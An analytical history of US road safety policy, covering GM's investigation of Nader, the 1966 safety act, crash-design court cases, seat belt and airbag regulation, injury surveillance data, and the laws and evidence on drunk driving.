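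Meanwhile, GM was having Nader investigated. Shortly before his book appeared, the company had hired a lawyer, who chose a private detective named Vincent Gillen. Investigators asked Nader's friends and relatives why he wasn't married and whether his Lebanese parentage had made him anti-Semitic. The day after Nader testified, two men asked a guard at the Capitol where he had gone.

On March 9 GM admitted to a "routine investigation", and on March 22 its president, James Roche, apologized at a televised hearing. Gillen had secretly recorded the lawyer's instructions to find something on Nader "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up". GM paid Nader $425,000 in 1970 to settle his lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing.

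The Senate passed the car safety bill 76 to 0 in June, and the House passed its version 317 to 0 in August. President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9, 1966, and put Haddon in charge of the new agency, later called NHTSA, that would set standards for cars. At the ceremony Johnson complained that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft shoulders, drunk drivers or deer caused more accidents. Haddon could require collapsible steering columns without knowing that, because they reduce injuries to drivers whatever causes the crash.

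Cornell's results on ejection came out in 1954 and 1958, but Congress didn't pass a car safety law until 1966, so the data can't explain why it acted then. Jerome Sonosky, Ribicoff's chief counsel, credited the scandal. When he heard that men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told Ribicoff that a strong safety bill had as good as passed. The trade paper Automotive News wrote that the law was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

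But the scandal doesn't fully explain the law either, since Ribicoff's hearings began a year before it and Johnson sent Congress his proposals on March 2, a week before GM's admission. Some kind of law was probably coming. GM's blunder made the law stronger and Nader's book a bestseller. It also made opposition embarrassing, which may be why nobody in either chamber voted against the bill.

The injury data had two effects that did not depend on the scandal. Manufacturers changed their door locks for 1956 after Cornell's report on doors, when no law required it. Later, when the government gained the power to set safety standards, the research showed Haddon's agency which parts of a car injured people and what would work better. Without it, the agency would have had little idea what to put in its rules. The steering column rules extended criteria that the General Services Administration, which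 buys the government's cars, had already set for its own vehicles. Nader read DeHaven's 1942 article as a law student and believed that Cornell's work had deeply impressed Congress, though he was not a neutral witness.

### The courts and the second collision

Injured people were also suing car makers, and judges had to decide whether cars should be designed for crashes. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), another vehicle had hit the side of a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon and killed its driver. The suit blamed the car's X-shaped frame, which, unlike some competitors' frames, had no side rails to resist the blow. A federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the claim by two votes to one. The majority held that a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, even if GM could foresee them. It noted that GM also knew cars sometimes ended up in water, yet nobody expected the company to fit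 pontoons. It said that any requirement to build cars that were safe to crash in should come from legislators.

Less than two years later, an appeals court in St. Louis disagreed. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision had driven the steering column of a 1963 Corvair into the head of its driver, Erling Larsen. He claimed that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. The court let his suit proceed. It reasoned that collisions were clearly foreseeable, citing estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A manufacturer had to take reasonable care that the design would not add to the injuries in a crash, though it didn't have to build a car that was accident-proof or could float. It would have to pay only for the added injuries.

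Careless driving thus became a kind of foreseeable misuse. Even if a driver was at fault for a crash, the manufacturer could be liable for injuries the steering column caused him. Other courts followed *Larsen*, and the court in Chicago abandoned *Evans* in 1977. The new rule was hard to apply because a plaintiff had to show what would have happened to him in a safer car. Tourin had calculated this for groups of people, but he warned that nobody could determine it for a particular person.

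### Counting injuries every year

Cornell's sample came from a research project that relied on the voluntary help of state police and doctors. In the 1970s the federal government set up permanent injury surveillance, the routine collection of data on deaths and injuries and the products and circumstances involved.

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which dates from 1972, tracks injuries involving household products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission runs it, using emergency department records from a nationally representative sample of about 100 hospitals. A coder enters the patient's age, the injury, the product involved and a short description. If several hospitals report toddlers burned by the same type of heater, the commission can estimate the national number without first deciding whether the parents were careless. But an entry shows only that the product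 was involved, so investigators must still find out whether it was defective.

The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which NHTSA has run since 1975, counts every crash on a US public road that kills someone within 30 days. Analysts in each state compile the records from police reports, licence files and medical documents.

Using FARS data, NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, and that the annual number rose from 115 to 27,621. The total comes from a statistical model and includes lives saved by seat belts, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wore them. Crash data can also show that a rule achieved less than its backers hoped. A 1989 evaluation cited in NHTSA (2000) found that the 1968 federal door latch standard had reduced the risk of death from ejection by 15 percent. Between 1988 and 1996, an average of 2,513 people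 a year still died after being thrown out through open doors.

Few other industries that have blamed users face anything like FARS. Congress restricted federal research on guns for decades, social media platforms control most of the research on their own users, and AI incident databases rely heavily on press reports.

FARS was still running in 2025, and it recorded 40,901 road deaths for 2023. After staff cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in April 2025, NEISS reportedly stopped collecting data on several kinds of injury outside the commission's remit, including those from car crashes. In May, President Donald Trump removed three of the commission's five members, and his administration proposed moving its work into the health department. Another member resigned in August, leaving one.

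## Seat belt laws or airbags, 1967 to 1998

The 1966 Act let federal officials require seat belts in every new car, but most Americans left them unfastened. For the next 30 years car makers, insurers and regulators argued about what to do for people who wouldn't buckle up. States could fine them (a behavioural remedy), or the government could require a device that protected them anyway (a design remedy). Both remedies address the same injuries, so their results are easier to compare than those in most disputes over dangerous products.

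### How belts and airbags work

A seat belt ties the occupant to the car so that he slows down with it. If a car hits a wall at 30 miles per hour and its front end crumples by two feet, a belted driver stops over the same two feet and, by DeHaven's formula, decelerates at about 15 g. An unbelted driver keeps moving at 30 miles per hour until he hits the steering wheel or dashboard, and if that dents by two inches, he decelerates at about 180 g. The belt also keeps him from being thrown out, including in a rollover. But it presses on narrow strips of the body, which can break bones in a severe crash, and it works only if he fastens it.

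An airbag is a bag folded into the steering wheel or dashboard. When a sensor detects that the car is slowing more sharply than a preset limit, gas fills the bag almost instantly, and the bag deflates as the person sinks into it. This gives the person more distance to stop and spreads the force over the face and chest. The airbag works without any action by the driver, but it gives no protection in rollovers or rear-end collisions.

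Regulators called devices that need no action by the occupant "passive restraints". Besides airbags, these included automatic belts, which were attached to the door and wrapped around the occupant as the door closed.

### Why regulators wanted passive restraints

The Department of Transportation proposed passive restraints in 1969 because so few people used ordinary belts. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of airbags, describes several tests that supported the department's pessimism about belt use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, watched more than 4,000 drivers of recent cars and found that 16 percent wore lap belts in large cities and 9 percent in small ones. The institute also paid for Albaum's history, and he says he isn't neutral.

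In 1972 the institute showed frequent television messages about seat belts to half of the 13,000 subscribers to a cable network and used the other half as a control group. Belt use did not differ significantly between the two groups. A federal rule requiring cars to buzz and flash a warning for a minute did little better. In cars with the warning, 18 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 16 percent in cars without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

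Legal penalties worked much better. In December 1970, the Australian state of Victoria passed a law that fined people who did not wear belts. Belt use rose to 75 percent in metropolitan areas and 64 percent in rural areas. Over nine months, car occupant deaths fell 24 percent in metropolitan areas and 13 percent in rural areas compared with the same months a year earlier. A one-year comparison can mislead, but New South Wales had similar results after passing its own law.

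Persuasion alone had failed, so the United States had to choose between a belt law and an automatic device. But state governments made traffic law, and the federal agency's power was mainly over cars.

### Car executives at the White House, 1971

On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, and Lee Iacocca, its president, met President Richard Nixon in the Oval Office to complain about the planned rule. Nixon told them his views were "extremely pro-business" and called consumer advocates "enemies of the system". According to the transcript in Frontline's *Rollover*, Iacocca mocked the department for believing that citizens "must be protected from their own idiocy". He also called shoulder harnesses and headrests "complete wastes of money", though he admitted that collapsible steering columns were probably saving lives.

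His main argument was cost. Ford expected safety and pollution rules to raise the price of its cheapest car while Japanese makers paid much lower wages. That was a reasonable worry for a car company, but the rule also had large expected benefits. Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) quotes a White House memo with the department's estimates that airbags would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year by 1976 and would save 5,500 lives a year once almost every car had them. That is between $270,000 and $360,000 for each death prevented, before counting the 200,000 disabling injuries the department also expected airbags to prevent each year.

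Three days after the meeting, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman told the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, that the President wanted the order suspended. He described the car makers as "an industry which are basically our friends". Volpe thought this was a mistake but complied. The revised rule delayed the requirement until the 1976 models. A White House aide reported that industry leaders found the delay "entirely acceptable" but would say in public that they had wanted more time.

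All the American car makers except GM then challenged the rule in court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court held that the government could require technology still under development, but it rejected the test procedures, partly because the crash dummy's neck was too stiff.

Car makers also told the public that customers did not want airbags. In 1972 Chrysler published a survey of 270 couples, 84 percent of whom preferred seat belts and 3 percent airbags. Chrysler had given the couples a statement listing many disadvantages of airbags and few of belts. The year before, GM had surveyed 630 recent buyers and shown them films of airbags and automatic belts in action. About half preferred airbags at nearly every stage of the survey, including after they heard the price. GM did not make that survey public until years later.

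### The car that would not start

Ford instead promoted the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Mother Jones (1977) called it a "crafty little system" for heading off airbags but conceded that it was a sensible compromise, because people who had to wear belts would not need airbags. The revised rule let manufacturers use it on cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, and most did.

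Drivers hated the interlock, which was a change to the car but worked by controlling the driver every time he turned the key. In 1974 Congress barred safety standards from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to comply. It also banned continuous buzzers and gave itself the power to veto future rules on passive restraints.

The agency had originally insisted that automatic belts not be detachable. In April 1974 it accepted a car maker's proposal for an ordinary latch, provided that an interlock and a buzzer discouraged people from leaving the belt undone. When Congress banned both devices, the agency dropped that condition but still allowed the latch. A manufacturer could then comply with a rule on automatic protection by fitting a belt that the owner could unhook once and never use again, though this effect of the ban took years to emerge.

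### From the 1977 mandate to the Supreme Court

Justice Byron White wrote for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) that the government had issued about 60 notices on the rule. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman judged passive restraints affordable and technically feasible, but he suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist, and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, cancelled the trial in 1977 and ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts.

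Officials had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags, but by 1981 car makers planned automatic belts for about 99 percent of them, most of them detachable. The new Reagan administration, citing the industry's economic difficulties, reopened the question and then withdrew the rule. It argued that owners would detach the belts, so the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, a critical collection of industry predictions, quotes a letter in which GM had urged the White House budget office to support withdrawing the rule.

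State Farm, a car insurer, sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags. The agency still thought airbags worked, so if detachable belts were useless, the obvious response was to stop accepting them. Justice White noted that "not one sentence" of the agency's explanation discussed an airbags-only rule.

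The justices split five to four on whether the agency had been too quick to dismiss detachable belts. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts, and 84 percent of people in those cars wore them, compared with 34 percent in Rabbits with ordinary belts. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the minority, defended the agency's doubts about this comparison because the buyers had chosen the automatic belts and the cars had an interlock to discourage detaching them. Both objections are fair, but when GM removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes with automatic belts, use was still 70 percent, compared with 31 percent for ordinary belts.

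White's main argument was that, because of inertia, people who never get around to fastening an ordinary belt would also never get around to detaching an automatic one. The agency's own surveys supported this, since only 20 to 40 percent of the public opposed wearing belts, and most other non-users forgot or found them a nuisance. Much of what looked like carelessness therefore depended on whether the belt fastened by default. Rehnquist replied that a newly elected administration was entitled to weigh costs and public resistance differently, as long as it stayed within the law.

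### Elizabeth Dole's offer

Elizabeth Dole, who had become Secretary of Transportation in 1983, issued a rule in July 1984 that restored the requirement for airbags or automatic belts. The requirement was to start with 10 percent of each company's cars in September 1986 and reach all of them in September 1989. A car with an airbag earned extra credit toward the quota. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed belt laws that met federal criteria.

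Her staff had estimated how many more lives each policy would save each year than ordinary belts did at the rate of use at the time, 12.5 percent. The figures below, which Albaum reprints, are midpoints of wide ranges and assume every car has the equipment.

| Policy | Assumed belt use | Extra lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airbags alone | none | 6,190 |
| Airbags with lap and shoulder belts | 12.5% | 6,830 |
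| Automatic belts | 20% | 750 |
| Automatic belts | 70% | 6,270 |
| Belt laws in every state | 40% | 3,220 |
| Belt laws in every state | 70% | 6,720 |

Belt laws that achieved Victoria's rate of use would thus save about as many lives as airbags, and almost at once, while airbags would take a decade or more to spread through the country's cars. The laws would also be far cheaper. The department put the cost of an airbag at $320 a car, and manufacturers said $800. But a law that people ignored would save few lives. Puerto Rico had passed a belt law in 1978 but barely enforced it, and fewer than one motorist in ten complied.

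Insurers opposed the offer because they thought the country could have both belt laws and airbags. William Nordhaus, an economist working for them, estimated that waiting for state laws or a trial programme would cost $5 billion to $14 billion. Car makers wanted belt laws but objected to linking them to airbags, and complained that a rule that varied by state would be expensive to follow.

But once the rule was in force, it gave car makers a strong reason to campaign for belt laws, since their cars already had belts. They financed a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, and spent tens of millions of dollars. GM and Chrysler executives lobbied state legislators in person. One was Iacocca, by then head of Chrysler, who had told Nixon that shoulder harnesses were a waste of money.

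The car industry paid to promote seat belt laws, which regulated drivers' behaviour, to avoid a more expensive rule on car design. The laws were still worth having, and it's doubtful that states would have passed them so quickly without the threat of that rule.

Many of the state laws fell short of Dole's criteria, so they did not cancel the airbag rule. Missouri's set a $5 penalty and did not let police stop a car for a seat belt violation, according to notes on the case at LSU. In 1986 an appeals court declined to rule on the escape clause because too few states had qualified for it to take effect, and remarked that it "may well never be implemented". The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* cites that remark in defending Dole's rule. The deadline passed in 1989 without enough qualifying laws.

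Many manufacturers first complied by installing automatic belts, but buyers thought airbags were safer, and by the early 1990s driver airbags had become a selling point. In Nader's *Airbags and Nixon*, Iacocca accepts an award for putting them in every 1990 Chrysler built in the United States and says that they have "flat out saved people's lives". In December 1991 Congress ended the choice between the two by requiring airbags in all cars from the 1998 model year and in vans and light trucks from 1999.

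### What belts and airbags achieved

NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45 percent in a car and about 60 percent in a light truck. A frontal airbag without a belt reduces a driver's risk by about 14 percent, and both together reduce it by about 50 percent. These figures cover all crashes, and airbags reduce the risk considerably more in frontal ones.

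In the 1983 hearings, the Insurance Institute called the agency's 20 percent estimate for airbags too low and argued for at least 35 percent. The actual figure was lower than both, and the car makers were right that belts were the better device.

Seat belts reduce the risk of death by 45 percent only for people who wear them. Suppose that 1,000 people would die in a year with no restraints, and that people who buckle up have the same kinds of crashes as those who don't. If 12.5 percent of people wore belts, belts would save 56 lives, while airbags alone would save 140. Belts would save as many lives as airbags alone at about 31 percent use. At 90 percent use, belts would save 405, and adding airbags would save about 60 more.

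Airbags were thus the better choice for the United States in 1984, when few people wore seat belts, but not after belt use became common. Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* reports that belt use rose from 13 percent when Dole signed her rule to 79 percent in 2004. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection* gives 90.7 percent for 2019, based on daytime roadside observation of people in front seats. People who die in crashes are much less likely to have been wearing belts than the people observed.

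NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts, which depend on people to wear them, account for about 330,000 of those lives, or 54 percent, and frontal airbags for about 43,000. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) counts 31 types of technology in that study, so belts saved more people than the other 30 combined. A newer NHTSA study estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019.

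### Children killed by airbags

Airbags also killed people who would otherwise have survived their crashes. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths to frontal airbags between 1990 and 2008, and most of the victims were children. Typically, the airbag inflated at full force and hit an unbelted child who had slid forward when the driver braked, or a baby's rear-facing seat close to the dashboard.

Manufacturers and regulators had known of this danger since at least 1972. GM had sponsored tests, presented at a conference, that used baboons in place of small children and showed that a bag could seriously injure or kill a child who was out of position. At the same conference, GM engineers reported good results with child-sized dummies after slowing the inflation and using porous fabric. Dole's staff listed the risk to small children among the reasons not to require airbags in every car.

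The federal test made the problem worse. It required protection in a 30-mile-per-hour crash whether or not the occupant wore a belt, and stopping an unbelted man before he hits the dashboard takes a large, fast bag. The force of such a bag was dangerous for a child sitting too close. Parents had usually put the child in the wrong place or left the belt off, but this misuse was foreseeable to anyone who had watched families travel.

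The response to the airbag deaths included both design changes and safety advice. Starting with the 1998 models, manufacturers could install less forceful airbags, and later rules required more advanced ones. Car makers, insurers and safety groups also urged parents to buckle children into the back seat. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths happened in vehicles built before the 1998 models. The government estimated in 2004 that airbags had saved 15,000 people, but early passenger airbags endangered children more than they protected them.

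### Did safer cars encourage riskier driving?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman challenged the whole programme. He argued that drivers trade the risk of dying against the time they save by going faster, so if a belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less deadly, some will take more chances. Those drivers would still gain some protection, but pedestrians and cyclists would face more dangerous traffic with no added protection.

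Peltzman used trends from before the federal standards to predict how many people would have died without them. The actual total was about what he predicted. Fewer people died inside cars than he predicted, but more pedestrians died, so he concluded that riskier driving had offset the benefit.

The conclusion depends on the prediction, and a small error in it could change the result by thousands of deaths. Drivers are also unlikely to speed up because of a feature they don't know about, such as a collapsible steering column. Belts and airbags are a better test of Peltzman's theory because people notice them.

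State belt laws made such a test possible because they took effect in different years. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used them in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). If belts made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen as more people buckled up. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase, and total deaths fell, though by considerably less than NHTSA's estimates implied. One possible reason is that the people most likely to crash are the last to comply with a new law.

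Cohen and Einav's results suggest that belts have saved fewer people than the official total of 330,000. NHTSA calculates such totals from the number of people who died. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45 percent, then for every 55 belted people who die, NHTSA assumes that 45 others survived because of their belts. This method takes the crashes as given, so it would miss any that happened because drivers felt safer, though Cohen and Einav's results make it unlikely that there were many of those.

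## Drunk driving from 1980: when targeting conduct worked

In 1982, the first year for which NHTSA has figures, 48 percent of American road deaths happened in crashes with a drunk driver. By 1996 the share had fallen to 32 percent. Most government measures against drunk driving in those years targeted people who drank and drove rather than the design of their cars. Drunk driving is the best counterexample to the idea that blaming users only protects manufacturers.

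Police measure drunkenness by blood alcohol concentration (BAC), in grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) counts a death as a drunk-driving death if any driver in the crash had a BAC of .08 or above. That is the legal limit in every state but Utah, which lowered its limit to .05 in 2018.

### How the law changed

Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a driver with earlier drunk-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter. Governors appointed task forces, and President Ronald Reagan set up a national commission in 1982. *Publicized Sobriety Checkpoint Programs* (Bergen, Pitan and colleagues, 2014) credits citizen groups such as MADD with drawing media attention that made drunk driving less acceptable, while states tightened their laws.

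Older laws banned driving while intoxicated without setting a blood alcohol limit. Later "per se" laws made driving at or above a set limit an offence in itself. The limit was usually .10 or .15 at first, and in 1983 Utah and Oregon cut theirs to .08. Many states also let the police or a magistrate take away the licence of a driver who failed or refused the test, without waiting for a conviction. From the early 1980s police ran sobriety checkpoints, where they stopped cars systematically. American officers need some reason to suspect drinking before they demand a breath test, whereas Australian police can test everyone they stop.

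States made these laws, so Congress used highway money to influence them. In 1984 it threatened to withhold funds from states with a drinking age below 21, and by 1987 every state had complied. It did the same in 1995 for a blood alcohol limit of .02 or less for drivers under 21, and in its 2001 budget for the .08 limit.

### What each measure achieved

Shults, Elder and colleagues (2001) collected the studies of these laws in *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. Where they could, they used results that compared a state with its neighbours. If alcohol-related deaths fall by 20 percent in a state with a new law and by 12 percent next door, they attribute 8 percentage points of the drop to the law. The last row of the table comes from Bergen and colleagues' review of newer checkpoint programmes.

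| Measure | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit of .08 | 9 | 7% fewer alcohol-related deaths (median) |
| Lower limit for young drivers | 6 | 4% to 24% fewer crashes |
| Change in the drinking age | 33 | 10% to 16% change in crashes at the ages affected |
| Checkpoints, studies to 2000 | 23 | 18% to 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes (medians) |
| Publicised checkpoints, studies from 2000 to 2012 | 10 | 8.9% fewer alcohol-related deaths (median) |

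The evidence is strongest for the drinking age because states changed it in both directions. Several lowered it in the early 1970s, and some raised it again after more young people died. Fatal crashes rose by a median of 8 percent after the age went down and fell by 17 percent after it went up. But a higher drinking age fits poorly with the idea of blaming drunk drivers. It stopped people aged 18 to 20 from buying alcohol whether or not they drove, which opponents called unjust, and alcohol sellers lost customers.

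The evidence on the .08 limit is weaker. Several states brought in immediate licence revocation at about the same time, so the effects of the two laws are easily confused. Two studies that tried to separate them attributed falls of 5 and 8 percent to the lower limit. A comparison of Vermont with New Hampshire found a 45 percent increase in deaths, but each state had fewer than 100 such deaths in three years, so the result could be chance. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of earlier reviews, rates the effect of alcohol limits on their own as uncertain. One of those reviews found no benefit unless other measures came with the limit.

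Opponents said a .08 law would frighten social drinkers and do nothing about heavy ones. Five of the nine studies looked at deaths involving drivers at .10 or above, and those deaths fell in most states too.

The effect of licence suspension seems to depend on how soon it is imposed. Alexander Wagenaar and Mildred Maldonado-Molina compared 46 states in 2007 and found that immediate suspension reduced alcohol-related fatal crashes by about 5 percent, while suspension after a conviction had no clear effect.

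Milder penalties can also replace harsher ones. When California lowered the limit for drivers under 21 in 1994, 57 percent of those who received the new, lesser citation were above .08 and could have faced a drunk-driving charge.

Checkpoints work mainly by deterring drivers who never encounter one. Americans drive drunk about 80 times for every arrest, so the police can catch only a few, but a driver who has heard about checkpoints on the radio may think arrest is much more likely. Newer evaluations found weaker effects than older ones. Among six programmes run by Mid-Atlantic states and the District of Columbia, deaths rose in two, and only West Virginia's fall of 16.7 percent was clearly bigger than chance alone would produce. The older studies mostly counted crashes of all kinds, which may explain part of the gap.

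### Persuasion without the police

Television messages had failed to get Americans to wear seat belts, but publicity against drunk driving has done better, at least on first reading. In *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving*, Elder, Shults and colleagues found a median fall of 13 percent in alcohol-related crashes across eight good studies. According to the Community Guide's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, those campaigns tested their messages in advance, bought a lot of advertising, and ran in places that already had other measures such as visible policing.

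Yadav and Kobayashi (2015) reviewed 19 studies in *Effectiveness of mass media campaigns for reducing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes*. The studies that isolated the effect of publicity showed a median fall of 15.1 percent. Those that combined it with new enforcement showed a median fall of 8.6 percent, with a range from a 36 percent fall to a 15 percent rise. The larger fall doesn't establish that persuasion works alone, because some campaigns in the first group ran alongside random breath tests and speed cameras, whose effects the researchers had to remove with statistical models. When Yadav and Kobayashi pooled the seven studies with comparable data, the campaigns made no difference to the risk of alcohol-related injury or death.

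Publicity is probably worth adding to enforcement, because a checkpoint deters only people who know about it, but there is much less reason to think publicity can replace enforcement. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, another review of reviews, found too little evidence to say whether school programmes against drinking and driving work.

### How much of the fall was due to the laws

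*State of Drunk Driving Fatalities in America* (2026), published by a foundation that distillers fund, reports that drunk-driving deaths have fallen almost 44 percent since 1982. That is consistent with NHTSA's count of 11,904 deaths in 2024 and implies about 21,000 in 1982. Nearly all of the decline in drunk driving's share of road deaths came before 1996. The share then stayed between 30 and 32 percent for more than 15 years, and it was 30 percent in 2024. The number of deaths dropped to 10,196 in 2019 and jumped to 13,599 in 2021. It has fallen since then but remains above the 2019 level.

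Safer cars cannot explain the fall in drunk driving's share of deaths, since they also protect people in sober crashes. For every 100 deaths in crashes without a drunk driver, crashes with a drunk driver killed about 92 people in 1982, 47 in 1996 and 44 in 2024. Seat belts should have raised this ratio, because drunk drivers wear them less often. Among drivers of cars and light trucks who died in 2024, 64 percent of the drunk drivers were unbelted, compared with 41 percent of those with no alcohol in their blood.

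The economy doesn't explain the fall well either. Recessions reduce driving, especially for nights out, but most of the fall came during the recovery from the 1982 recession.

Demographic change is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Young adults are the most likely to drive drunk, and the baby boomers were 18 to 36 in 1982 but 32 to 50 in 1996. In 2024, 28 percent of drivers aged 21 to 24 in fatal crashes were drunk, compared with 19 percent of those aged 45 to 54. Americans also drank less per person after the early 1980s.

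Even if the .08 limit had cut drunk-driving deaths by 7 percent, checkpoints by 20 percent and immediate licence suspension by 5 percent, in every state and without overlapping, together they would have cut deaths by only about 29 percent. The ratio of drunk-driving deaths to others had fallen by about half by 1996, when most states had not yet adopted .08 and many did not run checkpoints. The drinking age accounts for some of the difference, but only among the young. An older population, lighter drinking and changed attitudes must account for much of the rest.

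The campaigns surely helped change attitudes, though it is hard to say by how much. MADD (2026) claimed to have saved nearly 500,000 lives since 1980. If that were right, other causes would account for almost none of the lives saved.

The stall after 1996 does not prove that the later laws failed, because a 7 percent cut in drunk-driving deaths everywhere would lower their share of all road deaths only from 32 to about 30 percent.

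### The alcohol companies and the "killer drunk"

Alcohol companies could accept a campaign against drunk drivers. Brewers ran advertisements telling customers to know when to stop, and distillers set up a foundation to promote responsible drinking. In 1988 Harvard's School of Public Health began persuading television writers to put designated drivers into their scripts, and the industry took up the idea. Having a designated driver is a sensible precaution for a group that is going to drink anyway. It also suits sellers, because only one person has to abstain and the others can drink as much as they like.

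The industry was less supportive of measures that might reduce sales. Brewers campaigned to reverse the doubling of the federal beer tax in 1991, and groups representing restaurants and beer wholesalers lobbied against a national .08 limit.

Before most of the campaigns began, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) that the image of the "killer drunk" had turned a complicated problem into a story about one immoral person. A man who drives home drunk may live in a town where the bars close at two and the last bus leaves at eleven. One could blame his crash on the transport system, the rules on selling alcohol or a car that didn't protect him, but the public had learned to blame only the driver.

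The figures support part of this criticism. Of the 11,904 people who died in drunk-driving crashes in 2024, 61 percent were drunk drivers, 12 percent were their passengers, and 27 percent were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. Most of the dead would have benefited from a more protective car, which Nader had wanted as a second line of defence even for drunk drivers.

But the campaign against drunk drivers did not prevent other safety measures. In 1984, Congress acted on the drinking age, which restricts alcohol sales, and Dole issued her airbag rule. Gusfield's criticism holds up best for alcohol taxes, which stayed low.

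### Gladwell's case for the driver

The writer Malcolm Gladwell took the opposite view. He argued in The New Yorker that the public worries too much about defects such as the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and that what really matters has to do with the driver (Taylor, 2015, *A radical look at auto safety*). He cited a study of Oregon, which had repeatedly cut its highway patrol. The study estimated that if the state had kept as many officers as it had in 1979, 2,302 fewer people would have died on its roads by 2005.

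Gladwell also claimed that the shortage of police killed more people in Oregon in an average year than died in total from Pinto fires, GM's faulty ignition switches and Toyota's sudden acceleration. That is hard to accept, because the Oregon figure works out at about 85 deaths a year, and GM's compensation fund accepted 124 death claims for the ignition switches alone.

He is right that defects cause a small share of road deaths. But by comparing drunk drivers with broken parts, he leaves out improvements to cars that had no defect, such as the collapsible steering column.

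His remedies are better than his comparison. He wanted more traffic police and higher liquor prices, because American federal taxes on alcohol are a third to a half of European rates. He quoted an economist's estimate that the 1991 tax increase prevented 6,500 deaths from accidents of all kinds in its first year. One estimate from a recession year is weak evidence, but a tax is the kind of alcohol policy that Gusfield thought the image of the "killer drunk" had drawn attention away from.

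### Why it worked

An officer with a breath tester can tell within minutes whether a driver's blood alcohol level is .08 or .03, and a court does not have to decide what a careful person would have done. Safe Driving Day had asked Americans to be careful in general, which nobody could check.

The penalty was also a credible threat. Few drunk drivers are caught on any given night, but checkpoints made losing a licence on the spot seem likely.

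Finally, the people who pushed for the laws, MADD, the police and public health researchers, had no alcohol sales to protect, so they could support a higher drinking age as readily as prison sentences for drunk drivers. The alcohol industry's advice to drink responsibly, like the gambling industry's later messages about responsible play, sets no numerical limit and carries no penalty for ignoring it.

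Even a perfect campaign against drunk driving would prevent only about 28 percent of road deaths. Crashes with a drunk driver account for 30 percent of deaths, and NHTSA estimates in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that alcohol is a causal factor in 94 percent of those crashes. Campaigns have made little further progress toward that limit since 1996.

### Back to the car

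An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to the starter, and the car will not start if the driver has been drinking. States require it for many convicted drunk drivers. The 1974 seat belt interlock annoyed new-car buyers, but the ignition interlock affects only people who have broken the law. In a 2011 review led by Randy Elder, re-arrests fell by a median of 67 percent while the interlock was in the car, then returned to the level of other offenders after it was removed.

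Interlocks for convicted drivers can do little about the national total, however, because only 6 percent of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had a drunk-driving conviction on their record from the previous five years.

In 2021 Congress required NHTSA to write a standard under which all new cars can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The law is named for the Abbas family, five of whom died in Kentucky in January 2019 when a driver at almost four times the legal limit hit their car. The system must be passive, like an airbag, so an ordinary interlock would not qualify. It can measure alcohol through breath or touch sensors, or infer impairment from camera images of the driver's eyes and from the way the car moves.

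The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of three years. In February 2026, NHTSA told Congress that no product on sale could detect impaired drivers accurately and passively, and it gave no date for a rule. Its main concern is error. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warned that even a system that is 99.9 percent accurate could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes.

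If the system made one error in every 1,000 trips, it would make about 227 million errors a year, nearly all of them by stopping sober drivers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove drunk 127 million times in 2020. Even if the system caught almost all of those trips, about 64 percent of the drivers it stopped would be sober. With one error in 10,000 trips, that share would drop to about 15 percent, but the system would still stop some 62,000 sober drivers a day. The device has to be extremely accurate because drunk trips are such a small share of all trips.

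A car that detects a drunk driver also needs a safe way to respond. Refusing to start is simple, but stopping in a lane of moving traffic could cause the crash the device is meant to prevent.

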